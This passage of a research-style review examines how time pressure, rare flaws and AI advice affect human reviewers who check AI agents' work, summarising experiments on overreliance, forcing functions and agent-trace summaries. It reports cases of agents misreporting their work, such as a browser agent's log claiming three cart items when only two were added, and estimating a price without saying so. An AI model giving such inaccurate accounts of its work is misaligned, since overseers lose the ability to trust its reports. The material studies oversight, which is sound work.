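Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) argued in *You can't not believe everything you read* that understanding a statement includes believing it at first, and that rejecting it takes a further, effortful step. They traced this idea to Baruch Spinoza and contrasted it with René Descartes's view that people can understand a statement first and judge it afterwards. If Spinoza was right, time pressure should make people accept more falsehoods without making them reject more truths, because only rejection needs the extra step.

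In a 1990 experiment by Gilbert and two colleagues, people read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "a tica is a fox", and then saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone interrupted them, and they had to respond to it quickly. Later they had to recall which statements were true. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, report that the interruption left recall of true statements about the same (55% without it, 58% with it) but cut correct recall of false ones from 55% to 35%.

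The 1993 experiments extended the finding from memory to decisions. In one, participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which black text was true and red text was false. Half of the participants also had to search for digits while reading the false parts. The false statements influenced the prison terms these distracted readers recommended more than those the other readers recommended. In another experiment, which used time pressure instead of distraction, false information about a college student affected how much hurried readers liked the student.

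Labels showed participants which statements were false, but someone reviewing an agent's work has no such labels. The experiments therefore test whether people can discount a claim they have been told is false, not whether they can discover that it is false.

Later work found limits to the effect. Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students faces with statements that were marked true or false. Learning that a statement was false revealed little about the person in some cases ("walks barefoot to work") and a lot in others ("owns a television"). Interruptions made people misremember false statements as true only when the falsity was uninformative. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), distracted people who first met a claim in a fact-check did not believe it more than people who had never seen it. They should have believed it more if understanding a claim always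 brought belief and distraction prevented people from undoing that belief.

Prior knowledge also helps people spot falsehoods. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) pointed out in *You don't have to believe everything you read* that the earlier experiments had used invented facts, which participants couldn't check against anything they knew. In their own experiments, people with relevant beliefs rejected false assertions efficiently, even while doing a second task. This suggests that a developer who knows that the shop uses the orders table could object to the word "redundant" almost immediately, while one who doesn't know this would have to rely on the agent's description.

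*The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) found that full attention does not always protect people from the influence of false statements. In the experiment, 74 students heard crime reports in which one voice read the true statements and another read the false ones. The false statements shifted judgements of the offenders by 0.57 standard deviations among students who listened undisturbed and by 0.48 among those who had to count verbs as they listened, a difference that was not significant. The bias was weaker when the statements came as a list instead of a story, which may matter for how agents present their reasoning.

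These findings count against belief-first as a general rule, but hurried people may still be vulnerable to claims they cannot check against anything they know. More time may not help much with such claims. *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021) asked 70 students to judge obscure trivia, such as how long a wombat takes to digest a meal. One group had to answer within 650 milliseconds, while the other had no limit and was told to think carefully. The careful group took 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.35 for the hurried group, but was no better at telling true from false. Across both groups, students called 61% of the false statements true, and only 52% of the true ones.

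This resembles the diffusion model's case of misleading evidence. The students also judged 61% of the statements they had seen earlier in the session to be true, compared with 51% of new ones, and the deadline did not change this preference for familiar statements. But each statement had been on screen for three seconds before the clock started, so the deadline limited the time for answering, not reading.

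### Judging headlines quickly and then again

Judging news headlines is closer to a reviewer's task because people have to find the falsehood themselves. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) used a "two-response" method. In the main experiment, 1,012 people judged 16 headlines that had appeared on social media, half of them false. Most participants judged each headline twice. They first had seven seconds, roughly the average reading time in a pilot, and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time. Then they saw the headline again and gave a final answer with no time limit and no dots. A separate group answered only once, without a time limit.

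With more time, people accepted fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The ratio of the odds of accepting a true headline to the odds of accepting a false one rose by a factor of about 1.4. If false headlines are treated as flawed items, people caught more of them on the second look without noticeably more false alarms. The extra time helped equally whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics, which counts against the theory that people use extra thought mainly to defend their own side.

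However, the second answer was not quite as good as a fresh one. In a preliminary experiment with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, those who had first answered in a hurry were worse at telling true from false on their second try than people who answered only once, with time to think. The main experiment found the same effect for headlines that went against the reader's politics, but not for headlines that agreed with them. A hasty first answer seems to anchor the second. If this carries over to oversight, a developer who approved an action in a hurry is probably not the best person to review the log later.

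The design combines hurry with a memory task, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from time pressure alone. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, removed the memory task and separated sensitivity from response bias. After exclusions, 760 Americans judged equal numbers of true and false headlines. Half had six seconds per headline and lost a five-pence bonus if they overran, while the others had no time limit.

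| | No limit | Six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.7% | 69.6% |
| Sensitivity | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Response bias (negative means leaning towards "false") | −0.39 | −0.34 |

Sensitivity fell by 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.34. The change in response bias was too small to distinguish from zero. The hurried group got worse at recognising true headlines as well as false ones, so time pressure did not simply make people more gullible. If a deadline reduced the sensitivity of the web shop's reviewer by 0.26 and left the bias unchanged, the catch rate would fall from 60% to about 55%, and false alarms would rise from 49 to about 64.

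The two studies disagree about how time pressure affects judgment. Bago and colleagues found that people got worse at judging false headlines but not true ones, as the belief-first hypothesis predicts, at least when comparing each person's two answers. Sultan and colleagues found that people got worse at judging both. The dot task that distracted participants in the Bago study could explain the difference, since most of the evidence for the belief-first hypothesis also comes from distracted people. If so, a reviewer who handles approvals between other tasks may be more likely to approve things they should reject than one who is only in a hurry.

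Six seconds was also a mild limit. People in the pilot study took a median of 6.9 seconds when nobody rushed them, so many would have finished in time anyway. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016) had 20 observers compare faces at target speeds of one, two or four seconds. Accuracy was lowest at one second, the only speed they struggled to maintain. Deadlines like this reduce accuracy when they leave people less time than they need to take in the material.

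*Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* (1986) found that people told to read slowly noticed more contradictions between a text and their own memory of an event than people told to read fast. The slow readers were also harder to mislead.

### How much is already there in the first answer

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had earlier used the two-response method on reasoning problems, in studies from 2017 and 2019. Many people who gave the correct final answer had already given it in their first, fast response, so the extra time only let them confirm it.

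This is compatible with the results for headlines. In the experiment by Sultan and colleagues, people with no time limit scored 22.7 percentage points above guessing and people with a six-second limit scored 19.6 points above it, so the hurried group kept about 86% of the advantage.

The two-response method shows where that remainder comes from. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 flawed changes and rejects 60 of them on a quick first look. After a full review, the reviewer rejects 12 more but approves 4 of the original 60, so the catch rate rises from 60% to 68%. A company that recorded both answers, rather than only the final decisions, could see which kinds of flaw needed the extra time. It could then use quick checks for the flaws people see at once and save long reviews for the others.

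The method has another weakness besides anchoring. People who know they will get a second chance may not try very hard on their first answer, which would make deliberation look more valuable than it is. The group that answers only once helps to check for anchoring but not for low effort on the first answer.

### When flaws are rare

In the headline experiments, half of the items were false, and participants leaned towards rejecting. A reviewer of AI work usually sees mostly sound items. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss more targets when targets are rare. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Searchers who seldom found a target gave up sooner, even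 though they had no deadline.

The web shop's rate of 20 flawed changes in 1,000 is near the low end of that range. Cancers are even rarer in breast cancer screening, at three or four per 1,000 women. Better AI would make flaws rarer and therefore harder to catch. If the agents produced only 10 flawed changes in 1,000, but the reviewer's catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, missed flaws would drop only from 8 to 6. These catch rates are invented, but the experiments imply that the rate would fall as flaws became rarer.

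Stopping early explains only part of the problem, because searchers also seem to demand more evidence before they call something a target. In signal detection terms this is a shift in response bias, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) treat it as one in their meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Some shift is reasonable when targets are rare, but it becomes a fault if misses do far more harm than false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people that compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials.

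People miss rare targets whether or not they control the pace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) contrasts older research on vigilance, where a signal appears briefly, with screening, where the image stays until the examiner moves on. Vigilance tasks resemble live monitoring, and screening resembles held review. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) examines searches of moving displays, where quitting early can't directly explain the misses, and attributes them to people requiring more evidence when targets are rare.

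Making people take longer does not seem to stop them from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) recounts seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback, placed between the ordinary trials, improved detection, but they also raised false alarms.

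*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports a related success with test items and feedback, though mostly for the kind of target tested. This complicates the proposal to slip known errors into an approval queue. If every planted error is a deleted table, reviewers may get better at noticing deleted tables but stay just as likely to miss a wrong database address.

### From lay participants to expert reviewers

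The experiments with headlines measured the benefit of thinking longer about fixed evidence. Each headline fit on one screen, and the task was to judge it without investigating further. A developer with more time can also look things up, so a difference of three percentage points between six seconds and unlimited time is weak evidence about the difference between a ten-second approval and an hour spent reviewing a code change.

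Sultan and colleagues also limited their material to headlines of medium difficulty, dropping those that a large majority had judged correctly or incorrectly in earlier tests. Real review queues contain both extremes, from commands that plainly include the word "delete" to ones that look as harmless as the July command. An average over medium-hard headlines would not predict how much a deadline reduces accuracy on either.

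Expertise could make time pressure either more or less harmful. The experiments of Richter and colleagues imply that people who know a subject can reject familiar errors fast, and the students in the gambling study learned to cope with 15 seconds within one session. A deadline might therefore reduce an experienced reviewer's accuracy less than a student's. But experts also get the harder cases, including errors that only appear after several steps of reasoning, and none of these tasks required such reasoning. The tasks were also too short to show how judgement holds up over a working day. Sultan and colleagues' participants finished in about 20 minutes, and a mistake cost them five pence.

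The rare-target effect is better established outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, so professional training does not remove it.

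## Experiments on taking AI advice against the clock

The headline readers had to find falsehoods without help, but someone who checks AI work usually has an answer on the screen already and can accept it when short of time. How often people do so under a deadline varies between experiments. A timer sharply raised overreliance in a study with 316 people, but made no measurable difference to how often pathologists and military officers followed bad advice. In another study, people followed the AI less when they had less time to consider its suggestion.

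Most of these experiments used simulated advice, or simple classifiers that were wrong far more often than current models, so their percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. People's reactions to time pressure have probably changed less than the systems have.

### A timer in an alien hospital

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins also treated this alien but addressed fewer of its symptoms, so they earned half a point as the second-best answer.

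The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. One group saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Another answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change the answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of all three arrangements. Half of the participants saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, turned red at zero and then ran into negative numbers, but they could still answer after time ran out. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

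The table gives the results of the main experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer throughout or without it.

| | Average score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

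Among people who saw the advice first, the timer raised overreliance by 18 points, so their catch rate fell by the same amount. Their average score hardly changed, because someone who accepted every recommendation would still have scored 70%. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed most of the damage. The advice still helped people who were timed, since those without it scored only 51%.

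Overreliance also rose among people who answered first, but by an amount that could be chance. The two increases differ by 10 points, with a standard error of about 8.5 based on the reported standard errors. That difference could also be chance, so it doesn't prove that answering first protects people from time pressure. There is better evidence that, with the timer running, people who answered first overrelied less than those who saw the advice first. They also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

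The researchers first used a different design, in which 159 people each worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the timer. In that experiment, the timer raised overreliance in the advice-first group only from 51% to 56%, which was not significant. The effect of the time pressure seems to have carried over into the untimed blocks. People who started with an untimed block worked faster in their second untimed block, after a timed one, and were then about as fast as they were with the timer.

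Practice may also have made them faster, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The advice-first group averaged 48 seconds per puzzle in its untimed blocks, compared with 76 seconds for people in the main experiment who never saw a timer, and both groups spent 20 minutes on the puzzles. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn to do the task quickly and then keep doing it that way, even if it makes them less accurate. If the same happens at work, a developer who has spent the morning answering approval prompts may rush through the logs in the afternoon. The sessions lasted well under an hour, though, so nobody knows whether the habit would continue after a lunch break.

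Some people also overrelied on the AI more than others, and those who did so in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, people who overrelied scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. An organisation might therefore slow down only the reviewers who tend to overrely, but the groups in this analysis were small.

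### Conflicting results

Other researchers limited time differently and often got different results. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested medical experts. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time for a first answer from the time for weighing the AI's suggestion.

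In *Split-Second Decisions*, military cadets and officers decided whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with AI advice that was sometimes obviously wrong. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar drone task and describes two earlier experiments, one by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey and one by Tatasciore and Loft. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) builds on Rice and Keller's 2009 work.

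| Study | Task and participants | Time limit | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | Logic puzzles; 316 people online | 60-second timer that people could overrun | Overreliance up 18 points with advice first; up 8 points, not significant, with own answer first |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Share of tumour cells in tissue images; 28 pathology experts | 10-second countdown | Wrong advice overturned correct judgements in about 7% of cases with or without the countdown, but the errors were larger with it |
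| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning and estimating counts | Less time for the first answer, or less time to weigh the AI's suggestion | Depended on the task for the first answer; people followed the AI less when they had less time to weigh its suggestion |
| *Split-Second Decisions* | Simulated drone strikes; military cadets and officers | High or low time pressure | People followed wrong advice, but no more often under high pressure |
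| Rieger and Manzey | Luggage X-rays; laboratory participants | 4.5 seconds instead of 9 | Performance fell when advice came first, but not when it followed the person's own inspection |
| Rice and Keller | Searching for targets with an automated aid | Less time to search | People followed the aid more, which improved results when it was highly reliable |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Choosing unmanned vehicles for missions | 12 seconds instead of 25 | People detected fewer of the AI's errors |
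| Haduong and Smith | Genuine or fake hotel reviews; 302 people online | Bonus only for correct answers within 30 seconds | People stood by fewer correct answers when the AI was wrong, but pressure was not a significant predictor |

Some of the conflict between findings arises because studies measure different things. Rice and Keller measured the joint performance of person and machine. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, whereas under pressure they complied and did as well as the aid or better. In a similar simulated drone task with an unreliable aid, the extra compliance lowered overall performance. Under a deadline, an overseer can therefore catch a smaller share of the AI's errors while the joint score improves, if the AI is right most of the time. That would be acceptable for sorting luggage quickly, but not when the person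 is there to prevent a rare disaster.

### Forming a view first

The timing of the advice explains a good part of the remaining disagreement. Time pressure clearly increased acceptance in the alien puzzles when the advice came first, and it also led Tatasciore and Loft's participants, who had to accept or reject a recommendation, to catch fewer errors. The effect was weaker or absent among the pathologists, the hotel-review judges and the luggage screeners who inspected the X-ray before seeing the advice. The drone operators in Salatino and colleagues' experiment also saw the AI's recommendation only after looking at the details of the scenario.

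The diffusion model can explain why advice might have more influence under time pressure. In the master's thesis *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes with advice from an AI or a human, and fitted the model to their decisions. Advice mainly moved the starting point, so people began closer to the suggested answer before taking in any evidence. This head start matters more under time pressure because the boundaries are closer together.

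Suppose the evidence is good (v = 1, s = 1), but wrong advice shifts the start by 0.25 towards the wrong answer. The shift raises the error rate from 5% to 8% with boundaries at 1.5, and from 27% to 54% with boundaries at 0.5. The advice is equally persuasive in both cases, but the hurried person collects too little evidence to overcome it. Someone who gives a first answer before seeing the advice starts from neutral for that answer.

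When Van Rossum's participants had enough time, they were wary of relying on an AI that was only 60% accurate. Time pressure reduced this useful wariness, but it did not make people rely more on an AI that was 80% accurate. A hurried reviewer might thus accept more advice from a poor system without benefiting more from a good one.

The pathology study is weaker evidence than it seems against an effect of time pressure on how often people are misled. The 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, and two weeks later estimated it again with the AI's figure beside the image. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been right the first time ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. Half of those 38 estimates were made under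 the countdown.

With 19 cases in each condition, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction, which is more than half the rate itself. Nobody repeated the estimates without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency near the threshold. Across all images, however, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate under the countdown. In the 38 reversals, their final estimates were an average of 28 points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it.

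### Errors that extra time can reveal

A deadline should do the most harm when people can find the error but need some work to do it. In the alien puzzles, for example, a second-best medicine passes a quick check because it does treat the alien, and people have to search through the other rules to discover that a better one exists.

Errors in the drone tasks were much easier to see. For *Split-Second Decisions*, five expert officers picked out 15 scenarios in which an attack was clearly right and 15 in which it was clearly wrong. In Salatino and colleagues' experiment, 36 cadets and officers had either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide. Across both time limits, they attacked in 96% of the clear attack cases and 2% of the clear no-attack cases, which left little room for a deadline to increase errors. If a participant ran out of time, the next scenario began, so the 4-second results may omit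 some of the decisions that people found hardest.

People in *Split-Second Decisions* still chose an obviously wrong action more often when the AI recommended it than when they decided alone, with or without time pressure. Reviewers can therefore let an obvious error through for reasons other than lack of time. One possible reason is that they feel less responsible when an AI advises them. On a scale from −100 to 100, the 36 participants rated their responsibility at 75 without the AI and 69 with it. The shorter time limit lowered the rating from 73 to 71.

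At the other extreme, people who judge the hotel reviews unaided are right about 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, so the drift in the diffusion model is close to zero. Haduong and Smith included a condition without a deadline in which each wrong answer cost 80 cents. People spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy barely changed, and several admitted to guessing.

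The benefits of compliance also depended on difficulty. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, time pressure helped people make better use of a reliable aid mainly when the target was hard to find. They had less to gain from deferring to the aid when the target was easy to find.

### Where the limit falls and whether it binds

The finding by Cao and colleagues is consistent with the alien experiment, although it looks like the reverse, because a short deadline favours whichever answer is already in place. Their participants had already given an answer when the AI's suggestion appeared, and they generally tended to stick with it. Changing one's mind takes time, so people kept their own answer when they had little time for the final decision and were more likely to switch to the AI's when they had more. When people have no answer of their own yet, accepting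 the AI's is the quickest way to finish.

A developer who sees an approval prompt such as "delete table orders?" has usually not worked out independently what the agent should do next, so the agent's proposal is the answer they start from. Following the AI less is an improvement only when the AI is wrong, and a short final phase also stops people from using good advice to correct their own mistakes.

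The length of a time limit is a poor measure of how much it hurries people. In the alien puzzles, the advice-first group had a recommended limit of 60 seconds, which they could exceed, but they used 41 on average. For the hotel reviews, people averaged about 30 seconds without a deadline and 20 with a 30-second deadline. In both experiments, people left about a third of the allotted time unused, perhaps to keep a safety margin. A visible countdown may therefore shorten deliberation more than the deadline requires, and a company that wants reviewers to use a full minute might do better to hide the clock or allow 90 seconds.

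Rosbach and colleagues add that the time pressure pathologists face at work comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each image. A person with a pile of cases can take extra time on a hard one and make it up on the next. A countdown on each image removes that freedom, and may do more or less harm depending on how well people can tell which cases are hard.

### Language models and longer tasks

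Most of the tasks so far took about a minute or less. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes for a task that took 20 minutes on average in a pilot with no time limit. Participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in exchange for dropping lawsuits. They had to justify their decision in an essay based on seven documents of mixed quality. Some could ask a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o about the documents during the first third of the time, the last third or throughout, while others had no chatbot.

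The essay earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements of how trustworthy those documents were, and lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they started without it. No single comparison between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant, but the overall change in pattern between the two time limits was. The extra 20 minutes more than doubled the score of people without a chatbot but added less than a point for those who had it only at the beginning.

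Early users also stayed closer to what the chatbot had told them. Given the longer time, people who started alone made about two more arguments of their own, while those who started with the chatbot made hardly any more. With 30 minutes, people with continuous access correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without the chatbot. Participants' ratings of their own thinking barely differed between the groups, so asking reviewers whether they feel rushed or dependent would probably miss such an effect.

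The chatbot described the documents accurately in testing, so Zhi and colleagues measured how well people reasoned rather than how often they caught errors. Still, the result suggests that if a developer begins a held review by reading the agent's own summary of its changes, having half an hour may help little more than having ten minutes. Reading the changes first and the summary later might use the longer period better. With only ten minutes, the developer may need the summary to make any progress.

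Bringing in the model late also has an advantage. When people had 30 minutes, those without the chatbot wrote rather one-sided essays. Those who got it in the last third of that time made about as many arguments but balanced them better between the two sides. Asking a model for objections after forming a view could similarly help a reviewer who has become too sure that a change is safe.

In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 30 students advise an agent playing the arcade game Pac-Man. The agent asked which way to go about every 50 steps. In one round the students could take as long as they liked, and in the other the agent ignored any answer that took more than five seconds. Urgency did not affect the students' trust in the agent, but they reported less confidence in their own work. They filled in the final questionnaire only once, after both rounds, so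 the evidence is recollections from a small group. A reviewer who loses confidence might become less willing to overrule the agent, but the experiment did not test that.

### Slowing people down on purpose

If people accept advice because accepting it is quickest, a designer can try to make acceptance slower. One way to do this is with a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

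Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations, which let people check the AI's recommendation but don't require them to. One forcing function required people to decide on their own before they saw the recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues later tested this "own answer first" arrangement under time pressure.

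Forcing a person to write down an answer makes them do some of the work, whereas a person who must wait ten seconds for an "approve" button to become active can spend that time thinking about something else. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) investigated whether waiting has benefits of its own, with decisions such as parole in mind. People assessed an algorithm's accuracy better when it was slow to respond. Knowing how far to trust a system helps a reviewer decide how often to check it, but the reviewer still has to find the error in a particular answer.

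In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) treat overreliance on AI as a form of anchoring. People start from the AI's answer, adjust away from it step by step, and stop when further adjustment no longer seems worth the effort. On this account, stopping early is a reasonable response to limited time, and the remedy is to give people more time. In the first of two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, longer time allocations reduced anchoring and brought people's answers closer to their own knowledge. The researchers then designed a strategy that gives people more time on cases where the AI's confidence is lower.

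How well such a strategy works depends on whether the items the AI marks as doubtful are the ones it got wrong. On the saturating curve from the theory's worked example, a reviewer who has 100 minutes for 100 items and spends 60 seconds on each catches 51% of the flaws. Suppose instead that the AI marks 30 items as doubtful, and the reviewer spends 130 seconds on each of those and 30 seconds on each of the rest.

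| Share of flaws among the 30 doubtful items | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 63% |
| 49% | 51%, the same as with equal time |
| 30% (the AI's doubts carry no information) | 43% |

In the July database case, the agent was evidently confident that it had the right address, so this scheme would have given its error the shortest review. A rule that also gave more time to largely irreversible actions would lengthen their review even when the agent was confident.

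### What slowing down costs

The most direct drawback of answering before seeing the advice is the extra reviewer time, and the time needed per flaw caught grows quickly as flaws become rarer. In the alien experiment with the timer running, people who answered first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than people who saw the advice first, and their overreliance was 15 percentage points lower. About 40% of the recommendations were flawed. Over 100 puzzles, answering first would take an extra 23 minutes and prevent people from accepting about six flawed recommendations, which is about four minutes for each. If the delay and the reduction in overreliance were the same in the web shop, where 2% of changes are flawed, reviewers would spend an extra 78 minutes for each additional flaw caught. That much time is worth spending to prevent the loss of a customer database, but hardly to prevent a misspelt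 button.

Reviewers also tend to dislike the methods that work. Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and preferred it. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy mental effort, gained the most. The reviewers most inclined to approve without thinking may therefore benefit least from a forcing function, although the 15-point gain for heavy followers on hard alien puzzles hints at the opposite.

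*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much friction can add to mental load and reduce performance. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies finding that forcing functions may increase automation bias, which it links to "alert fatigue" among physicians. If reviewers had to pause before every database change, they could start clicking past the pauses. Requiring a pause only before dangerous commands would keep pauses rare, provided that something other than the reviewer can recognise those commands.

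People who must commit to an answer may also dismiss good advice. The AI moved only 67 of the pathologists' 560 assisted estimates across the 25% threshold from their first estimates, and 29 of those changes were corrections. Rosbach and colleagues observed that the experts were largely unwilling to adopt a recommendation that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the recommendation was right. This reluctance is partly useful in someone whose only job is to catch the AI's errors, but it becomes a problem when that person's own first answer is often wrong.

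Delay can also change how much people trust the system. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly. According to Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences*, the evidence comes from nine studies with 1,928 people, on subjects from sports results to employee absence. But Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* describes the opposite risk with current AI models, whose users may take a longer wait as a sign of better work and trust the answer too much. People may have learned from chatbots to associate waiting with effort. If so, a pause that looks like the AI's processing time could increase overreliance, while a pause clearly meant for the reviewer to think, with a question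 to answer in the meantime, would be less likely to mislead.

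## Experiments on checking finished AI work at the reviewer's own pace

Without a time limit, a reviewer can read a whole trace, rerun a test or look something up. But people who checked finished AI work under little or no time pressure accepted many wrong answers. Some lacked the knowledge to recognise the error. Some read an account of the work that made a wrong answer look right, and others had little reason to keep looking after a few checks had passed.

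### Checking a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as often as they liked. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

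| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Most of the errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the log showed three items added to the cart and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Handling three tasks in a one-hour session may have contributed to these misses.

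In the second study, participants did not have to juggle tasks. They returned to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, using one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
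|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

People with the flowchart spent over two minutes longer on wrong answers than people with the citation summary, and recognised fewer of them. Longer review was therefore not reliably better. The comparison is rough, because each summary was used for different tasks and the times include thinking aloud.

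For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the original trace and linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. They could use the web freely. A timer turned red after five minutes, but they could continue, so they largely set their own pace. The counts in the next table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

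| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time when missing a wrong answer | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages in units of the spread between individual results:

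g = correction for small samples × (difference between the averages) / (standard deviation)

People recognised errors 41 seconds faster with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after correction, where the minus sign means the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gain in accuracy was only 0.18 and came entirely from two fewer false alarms, as the catch rate stayed at 54%. Confidence after a missed error rose by 0.85.

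With 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The averages are still evidence against the idea that people missed errors because they rushed. With the original display, participants spent on average only 19 seconds less when they missed an error than when they caught one, and less than five minutes in either case.

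### How a reasonable process hides a wrong step

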